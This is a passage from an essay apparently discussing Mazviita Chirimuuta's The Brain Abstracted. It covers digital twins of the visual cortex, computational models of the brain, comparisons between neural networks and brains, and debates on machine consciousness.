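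Chirimuuta does not choose between the three futures, because she finds some merit in each. The limit in the first is real, since even the researchers who redirect their efforts concede that they cannot follow the brain's processing in detail. Their work also shows that the relationship between understanding and control can change without ending neuroscience. The third future shows how well automated science fits empiricism, so anyone who finds such science unsatisfying has to question empiricism too. She concludes that neuroscientists have not given up on understanding the brain, although they may come to understand less of it than they hope.

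### The case for engineering

Engineers can still look for principles. *Neuroscience needs engineers*, an essay in The Transmitter by a neuroscientist in Cambridge's engineering department, argues that they can help find them. According to the essay, brains are purposeful systems and such systems do not work by accident, so "there must be principles at play".

The essay's main example is flight. Early aircraft designers learned from birds how wings and tails can change shape to steer and stabilise, although people often say that aircraft succeeded once their designers stopped copying birds. Biologists who study bird flight now borrow methods from control engineering. The essay recommends a similar exchange in neuroscience. Researchers who build detailed simulations hoping that something about brain function will emerge could aim instead for a model that predicts activity in real time, so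 that someone can use it to change a brain's state. Those who want to record from as many neurons as possible could ask how much detail they need to control a brain-machine interface. Goals like these have a clear standard of success, and the author expects failures to be informative too.

This is a good argument for engineering as a check on theory. It is a weaker defense of the engineering approach as Chirimuuta describes it, which does not require explanatory principles. A large network can meet a practical target without anyone learning which principles were responsible, and meeting the target then does little to test a theory. The author would probably not be troubled by some of this, since he praises engineers for admitting the limits of their understanding and working around them, and doubts that there is a grand unified theory of the brain.

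### What digital twins have explained

Since Chirimuuta's book appeared, neuroscientists have used predictive networks to make discoveries about the visual cortex. They call such a network a digital twin when it predicts the responses of individual recorded neurons well enough to stand in for them in experiments. An animal can look at thousands of pictures in one session, but its twin can process more than a million.

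The most ambitious twin is a foundation model, a model trained on a large body of data so that others can adapt it to new cases. Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, trained the model's shared core on more than 900 minutes of recordings from eight mice, covering about 66,000 neurons. To adapt it to a new mouse, they left the core unchanged and fitted only the other parts. With 16 minutes of natural video from the new mouse, the model predicted responses to drifting striped patches, which it had never been trained on, about as well as a model trained from scratch on more than an hour. It could also distinguish anatomical types of neuron by the functional properties it had learned.

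Such accurate predictions do not show that the model works as a mouse's brain does. In *How 'Neural' is a Neural Foundation Model?*, Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026) examined the model's internal units much as a physiologist examines neurons. Its recurrent stage organised stimuli in a way that resembled the mouse's visual cortex. An earlier stage contained a group of highly active units, with no counterpart in the retina, that responded to all stimuli alike. The last stage fitted the recordings by combining many specialised features instead of using a biologically plausible mechanism. Bertram and colleagues call the model only a "partial digital twin". Their findings support Sinz's side of the argument about whether different systems converge on one solution, but only indirectly, because the network's task was to predict neural activity rather than to see.

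Improving a model's predictions may still give it some recognisable structure. *Beyond Neural Activity Prediction* (Lima and Beyeler, 2026) compared several digital twins of the mouse's primary visual cortex, which had different designs but were trained on the same data. The twins that predicted neural activity better also tended to contain information about orientation, contrast and motion that a simple linear method could read out more easily.

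#### New findings about neurons

A twin can be useful even if its insides are unlike the brain's, because researchers can use it to find patterns and then look for them in animals. In *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026) asked how much an image can change without losing its effect on a neuron. They trained a network on mice's responses to 5,100 natural images, then used it to design 20 images for each neuron. The images had to be as different from one another as possible, while each still produced at least 85% of the predicted response to the neuron's best image.

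The images revealed a kind of neuron that nobody had described before. It responds to one fixed pattern in one part of its region of the visual field, and to almost any piece of a certain texture in the other. Ding and colleagues suggest that such neurons help to detect the boundaries of objects, where texture often changes abruptly. In the mice, the designed images produced about 75% of the response to the best image, somewhat less than the model had predicted. The researchers could hardly have made this discovery by showing natural pictures at random, because the model predicted comparably strong responses to only 0.006% of the 41 million image patches they searched.

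Here control tests something that people understand, because the researchers could say in words what the neurons respond to, and the designed images let them check it. In the 2019 V4 experiment, the images mainly tested the network. The new finding is still partly descriptive, and the role in detecting boundaries is a hypothesis. But Ding and colleagues also used the foundation model to study a mouse whose neural wiring other researchers had mapped. They found that neurons tended to tolerate more variation than the neurons that sent them signals, which is a first step towards explaining how the tolerance arises.

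In *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons*, Karantzas, Franke and colleagues (2026) question the idea that a visual neuron is mostly silent until its preferred feature appears. They used digital twins to predict how macaque neurons in the primary visual cortex and V4 would respond to 1.2 million images, then examined the images with the weakest predicted responses as well as the strongest. Many neurons had a fairly high resting firing rate, and one kind of feature raised it while another lowered it. Recordings from mice showed the same pattern. Karantzas and colleagues think neurons could represent more features this way, and they connect the finding to recent anatomical evidence that inhibitory neurons target particular cells.

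These conclusions apply only to neurons that the models predict well. Karantzas and colleagues kept 98% of their neurons from the primary visual cortex but only 52% of those from V4. *Letting the neural code speak* (2026), which uses twins to describe monkey neurons in ordinary language, also kept 52% of its V4 neurons. The excluded neurons may follow more complicated rules, so a theory based on the rest could make V4 look simpler than it is.

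#### Shrinking the model

The most direct challenge to Chirimuuta comes from researchers who made an accurate model small enough to study. In *Compact deep neural network models of the visual cortex*, Cowley, Stan and colleagues (2026) began with a network of 60 million parameters that predicted the responses of V4 neurons very well. They then compressed it into models with roughly 12,000 parameters, 5,000 times fewer, and comparable accuracy. According to Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory's *AI, monkey brains, and the virtue of small thinking*, they wanted smaller models because a large network replaces one very complicated system with another, and Chirimuuta might accept that reasoning.

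The compact models begin with similar filters for simple features such as edges and colours, then combine the results in different ways to produce each neuron's preferences. By studying one model neuron that detects dots, Cowley and colleagues were able to propose a circuit that real V4 neurons might use, which experimenters can now look for. They also found that they could greatly shrink models of the primary visual cortex and the inferior temporal cortex.

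The compact models have far fewer than the 100,000 parameters that Lillicrap and Kording considered too many to understand. The comparison is not quite fair, because they were discussing networks that classify images, and predicting the responses of single neurons may be easier. A model with 12,000 parameters is also much harder to grasp than the population vector, and nobody could predict its behaviour by reading the parameters. But the researchers could describe how it works in a few sentences, without returning to the inaccurate models of earlier decades. That is difficult to reconcile with the strict trade-off that Chirimuuta described in 2020. If experimenters find the proposed circuit for detecting dots, a network built for prediction will have led to an explanation of what some V4 neurons do and how they do it.

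## The brain as a computer, and what brains can tell us about AI

The engineering approach makes it seem natural to think of the brain as a computer, and then to expect computers to acquire the brain's abilities. *The Brain Isn't a Computer, and That Matters More Than You Think* (2026), a summary of a podcast interview with Chirimuuta, describes her central question as why people find it so obvious that AI could replicate intelligence. She answers that centuries of philosophical choices have encouraged people to treat minds as mechanisms and knowledge as disembodied information. *The Brain Abstracted* traces part of this history to how engineers study machines.

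### Reverse engineering an organ

Reverse-engineering a device means working out its design by examining its parts and behaviour. Descartes recommended this method for studying nature in 1644. He wrote that someone experienced with machinery who knows what a machine does can look at a few of its parts and guess the design of the parts they cannot see. He had tried to find the hidden causes of natural effects in the same way. Like the rest of his physics, the method assumes that natural bodies work as artefacts do.

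Chirimuuta argues that neuroscientists who reverse-engineer the brain inherit this assumption. They also borrow their theories from existing devices. Engineers used Claude Shannon's information theory, a statistical framework for handling signals, before Fred Attneave and Horace Barlow applied it to responses in the visual system. Predictive coding, now a popular theory of what neurons do, began as a way to compress television pictures.

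Neuroscience and computing influenced each other. In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described the neuron as a simple device that adds up its inputs and either fires or does not. They showed that small groups of such devices could work as logic gates, the building blocks of a digital computer. McCulloch later called brains "a very ill-understood variety of computing machines". Von Neumann was more careful, and pointed out that the 1943 result did not prove that any such circuit occurs in nature.

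This history helps explain why neuroscientists find the computational picture convincing, but it does not show that the picture is false. Thermodynamics, for example, began with the study of steam engines but also applies to many other systems.

The picture is also useful. A single neuron has thousands of things an experimenter could block or alter, including ion channels, receptors and proteins, and no one could test every combination. Someone who assumes that the neuron's job is to process information can concentrate on whatever affects its signals and treat the rest as just keeping the cell alive. For example, to predict whether a neuron will fire faster or slower, a modeller can subtract total inhibition from total excitation and ignore which chemicals carried them. Chirimuuta thinks neuroscientists may be unable to do without this shortcut, but she adds that the ignored details still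 affect the neuron in ways the subtraction does not capture.

### Literal and analogical interpretations

On the literal interpretation, the brain performs the computations described in a successful model. Chirimuuta believes most neuroscientists hold this view. On her own analogical interpretation, the brain is like the model in some respects, and scientists' interests and methods partly determine which respects count. The model represents what she calls an "ideal pattern", a simplified pattern that scientists have drawn from the neural data.

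Her main example is a model of edge detection that David Marr and Shimon Ullman published in 1981. It describes cells in the cat's retina and in the thalamus, the next stage of the visual pathway, with the function

output = ∇²(G ∗ I)

Here, I is the image, G is a bell-shaped function that blurs it slightly, and ∇² adds the second derivatives of brightness in the horizontal and vertical directions. Where brightness changes sharply, the output has a peak on one side and a trough on the other, and crosses zero at the edge. Replacing a light edge with a dark one changes the signs of the output values but not their sizes.

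In the recordings that Marr used, the cat's neurons responded more strongly to a light edge than to a dark one, but he left this difference out of his model. Chirimuuta argues that another scientist could just as reasonably have included it and written down a different function. The claim that the neurons compute Marr's function therefore partly reflects his decision about what to count as noise.

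She also prefers the analogical interpretation because it avoids a philosophical problem. Countless computations can be mapped onto the states of a physical system as complicated as a brain, so a literalist needs a theory of which ones the brain really performs, and every such theory is disputed. Physicists who model an atomic nucleus as a drop of liquid have no comparable problem, because they need only say that the comparison helps and do not have to explain what makes the nucleus liquid.

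The philosopher Mark Sprevak, in *Reinterpreting Neurocomputational Models*, agrees that computational models simplify the brain but denies that this makes them mere analogies. A pocket calculator, for example, is clearly a computer. Saying that it computes addition is an idealisation, because addition is defined for any two numbers and the calculator can handle only those that fit on its display, but it still literally computes.

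Chirimuuta conceded to Sprevak that idealisation does not settle the matter by itself. But she replied that people built the calculator so that its workings would match the description closely enough to be useful, and that there is no reason to think evolution works like a computer engineer. Sprevak suggested that it might in effect, because an animal has to solve certain problems to survive, and natural selection could tune its brain to solve them without any designer. Chirimuuta answered that engineers design digital computers so that the software can be treated independently of the hardware, whereas in living things what a part does usually depends heavily on what it is made of and how it is built.

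This is a better argument than the appeal to a designer, but it supports a narrower conclusion. Chirimuuta limits her case to digital computers and allows that brains may be much more like analogue ones, in which function and physical structure are more closely connected. Burnston (2024), in *Mazviita Chirimuuta's The Brain Abstracted*, criticises the book for ignoring analogue computation, since neuroscientists now readily describe the changing activity of populations of neurons as computation. Someone who thinks the brain is an analogue computer could accept most of what Chirimuuta says about Marr's model.

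### The fallacy of misplaced concreteness

The "fallacy of misplaced concreteness", a term from the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead, is the mistake of treating a scientific abstraction as the concrete thing it simplifies. Chirimuuta thinks routine science can tolerate this mistake, because another researcher with a different model may notice what the first one missed. It does more damage when people use a model to decide what a mind is or how to treat a patient. Haueis describes an example from the symposium on Chirimuuta's book, where Nicolás Hinrichs discusses simultaneous recordings of a patient's and a therapist's brain activity. Some practitioners take synchrony between the two as a sign that therapy is working, but they cannot learn what happened in the session from a measure of synchrony.

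Chirimuuta finds the fallacy in an argument about AI that runs roughly as follows. The brain's abilities come from the computations it performs. If an artificial network matches people at a task and its internal activity resembles the brain's, it performs some of the same computations. It therefore has part of what makes a brain intelligent, and larger networks should acquire the rest.

#### Similarity between networks and brains

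Chirimuuta replies that a network can predict neurons' responses well without resembling neurons. Networks also make good predictions in molecular biology and meteorology, where nobody would claim that they resemble what they predict. She attributes their success to their huge numbers of parameters, the amount of data they learn from, and engineering techniques that stop them from fitting noise.

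The comparison with meteorology does not entirely fit the networks used in vision research. The network in the V4 experiment learned to name objects before anyone matched it to a neuron, and the features it had learned still helped predict neurons' responses. Cao and Yamins would expect this, since they think hard tasks have few solutions.

Chirimuuta cites two findings against the view that networks that classify objects well must do it the way the brain does. Adding brain-inspired features at first made networks better at classifying objects, but later networks improved without becoming more biologically realistic. If there were only one good solution, the better networks should have stayed similar to the brain. Networks trained on standard sets of photographs also tend to classify objects by texture, whereas people rely overwhelmingly on shape and can still recognize a shaved cat as a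 cat. Robert Geirhos and colleagues got a network to use shape by training it on images in which texture gave no clue to the object's identity. Chirimuuta considers this a makeshift fix, because people learn to rely on shape in a world where texture is informative.

#### Learning while acting

She also argues that brains and networks learn differently. A brain is made of living cells that constantly renew their materials, so it has to keep changing even to work as it did before. Animals learn while they act, whereas engineers typically train a network first and then hold its connection strengths constant. If they later train it on something new, it may lose what it learned before, a problem called catastrophic interference. To prevent this, engineers have tried adding new units for new material, limiting how far old connections can change, and reactivating old patterns during training. Chirimuuta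 thinks these methods may make networks more adaptable but do not remove the underlying difference, because learning and acting cannot be cleanly separated in a brain.

Language models have since blurred this distinction a little. A model can pick up a new rule from a few examples in a conversation and apply it immediately, although its connection strengths stay the same. The model thus adapts while acting, but it loses the rule when the conversation ends unless someone stores it or trains the model again.

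#### The locomotive and the horse

Chirimuuta's best-known image for the limits of the comparison is the steam locomotive. Nineteenth-century locomotives could pull heavy loads along flat ground better than the strongest horses. She imagines Victorian enthusiasts predicting that a few more generations of steam technology would produce engines that leap fences and perform dressage. People would have laughed, because pulling loads is only one simplified part of what a horse can do. Locomotives were so good at it because they did nothing else, and they needed rails to do it.

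She says the same of AlphaGo, the program that beat the champion Lee Sedol at Go, and of ChatGPT, which resembles a person in its ability to generate sentences. She argues that the comparison with a brain should fail for tasks beyond those the machine was built to replicate. Alan Turing described electronic computers as doing what a human operator could do by "working in a disciplined but unintelligent manner", and she thinks this origin still limits what digital machines can become.

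### What general-purpose models change

Chirimuuta's picture of networks as narrow experts is out of date. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real paid freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects, and later agents have scored higher. They still fall short of professional work on most of the projects, but their abilities are not limited to one task.

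Success on such projects contradicts her expectation that the comparison with people would fail as soon as a machine left its original task. It also weakens the locomotive example. The Victorians had never seen an engine jump, but if each new model had cleared a higher fence than the last, they would have had good reason to expect later models to jump higher still, regardless of how much engines had in common with horses.

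In the same way, people could expect larger networks to become more general because earlier ones had, without believing that networks and brains perform the same computations. Chirimuuta treats the literal interpretation as the main source of such expectations. She may be right about some researchers, but refuting that interpretation would not show that the forecast is wrong. She allowed in a footnote that networks trained by reinforcement learning, which improve by trial and error, might be more "supple" than image classifiers. But she doubted that their abilities would amount to more than an immense aggregate of a digital machine's basic operations. That description could be true of today's general-purpose models, and it sets no obvious limit on what such an aggregate can do.

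Her case against the literal interpretation is unaffected, since a model can complete a freelance project without working as a brain does. Completing one also does not show that the model is conscious. Chirimuuta counts sentience as part of general intelligence, so a machine that could do every freelance job but was not sentient would still lack general intelligence in her sense. It is clearer to separate the question of which tasks a machine can do from the question of whether it can have experiences.

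### Consciousness and the limits of the framework

When people look at a photograph of a face, they can name the person, and they also have a visual experience. A network can also name the person. Chirimuuta argues that no computational model of this kind could explain the experience, because the framework explains an ability only by features that brains and computers share. She assumes that today's computers are not conscious, so consciousness cannot be a shared feature, and the explanation has to leave it out however well the network recognises faces. She concludes that this gap comes from the framework and is not simply a fact of nature.

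Chirimuuta thinks this should puzzle anyone who takes the models literally. The philosopher Carrie Figdor, in *Why Does Simplification Rule Out Explanation?*, objects that nobody offers these networks as explanations of experience, and that a model isn't incomplete for leaving out something it was never meant to explain. Chirimuuta replied that optimists about deep learning expect larger networks to become conscious, and think researchers could then reverse-engineer them to explain consciousness.

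A literalist could also answer that a network might perform the brain's computation for recognising objects but lack a different computation that produces experience. Chirimuuta's argument does not exclude this, and she acknowledges that it concerns what the framework can explain, not which things can be conscious. But it does reveal a practical difficulty in building a conscious machine, because if consciousness makes no difference to performance in the models, an engineer cannot learn from them what to add.

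#### Replacing a brain neuron by neuron

Chirimuuta goes further and defends biological naturalism, the view that nothing without life can be conscious. Her main opponents are the philosophers David Chalmers and Susan Schneider, who have used a thought experiment to argue that machine consciousness is possible in principle. In it, surgeons replace a person's neurons one at a time with silicon devices that respond to every input exactly as the originals did. It seems implausible that the person's consciousness would fade or suddenly switch off, since each device does the same job as the neuron it replaced. If consciousness remains to the end, it must depend on how the parts are organised, whatever they are made of.

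Chirimuuta disputes the assumption that a device could perfectly substitute for a neuron. Simple models make it look easy to separate a neuron's inputs and outputs from the living material that produces them, but modellers make that separation for convenience. She compares the perfect substitute to the map in a Jorge Luis Borges story that is as large as the empire it shows. A device that matched a neuron precisely enough would have to be something like another neuron. She accepts that conscious silicon machines are conceivable but claims that the laws of nature in this world rule them out.

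Figdor does not think Chirimuuta has shown this. Modellers could add features that current models leave out, such as glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells. Chirimuuta would still need to explain which of the missing biological features matter for consciousness, and why nothing else could provide them. Chirimuuta answered that in biology structure and function depend on each other. A folded protein's function depends on its shape, for example, whereas the units in an artificial network have no anatomy. She compared researchers who look for consciousness in computation to someone who searches for lost keys only under the streetlight. But she admitted that her training in visual neuroscience had not prepared her to say where else to look.

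Figdor has the stronger argument. Chirimuuta shows that replacing a neuron would be far harder than the thought experiment suggests, and that nobody should assume it can be done, but this doesn't show that it is impossible. She notes that neurons can keep working normally despite changes in what their membranes are made of, so some biological details can vary without harm. Nobody yet knows which details consciousness depends on, or whether a non-living material could supply them.

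Burnston adds that such claims fit poorly with the rest of Chirimuuta's philosophy. If all scientific knowledge comes from some simplifying perspective, it is hard to see which perspective would allow her to say without qualification that the brain is not a computer or that computers could never be conscious. Her own principles seem to imply that she should draw neither conclusion.

#### Understanding as an activity of living things

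Chirimuuta also denies that machines understand anything. By "understand" she now means making sense of a world in which one acts, a broader sense than a scientist's grasp of a system. Her evidence comes largely from image classifiers. In one case, adding a texture too faint for people to notice made a network label a photograph of a beagle as an ostrich, with 99% confidence. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found in 2019 that such errors arise from features that help the network classify other images. Chirimuuta argues that people would call these features superficial because people have some idea of what a dog is beyond the data they have seen, while a network has only the data. She thinks this is because the network isn't alive, and only living things act on their own account.

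Mistakes by image classifiers are weak evidence about all possible machines, and they do not show that the classifiers failed because they were not alive. If being alive is part of what Chirimuuta means by understanding, nothing a machine achieves could be evidence against her claim, but the claim would then tell us little about what machines will be able to do.

#### Computers that are more like brains

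Chirimuuta does not rule out consciousness in machines made of living, metabolising material. She also told Figdor that it was an open question how far engineers could get with neuromorphic hardware, which imitates some of the brain's physical structure, although her bet was "not all the way".

Haueis reports that Zed Adams and Jake Browning distinguish two arguments for thinking that only living things have minds. One is that the brain's chemical and electrical processes are too entangled for a digital system to emulate. The other is that living systems use energy far more efficiently than the best computers. Adams and Browning ask which argument Chirimuuta endorses and whether the two are compatible.

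Both ideas appear in *Neuromorphic Computing and Practical Medium Dependence*, where Chirimuuta treats it as unknown how brain-like hardware must be to match the brain's combination of robustness, adaptability and energy efficiency. She argues that if cognition depends heavily on the properties of living cells, neuromorphic engineers will eventually have to work with synthetic biologists. This claim is more modest than the one about consciousness, and engineers can test it by measuring how much energy their machines use and how well they adapt.
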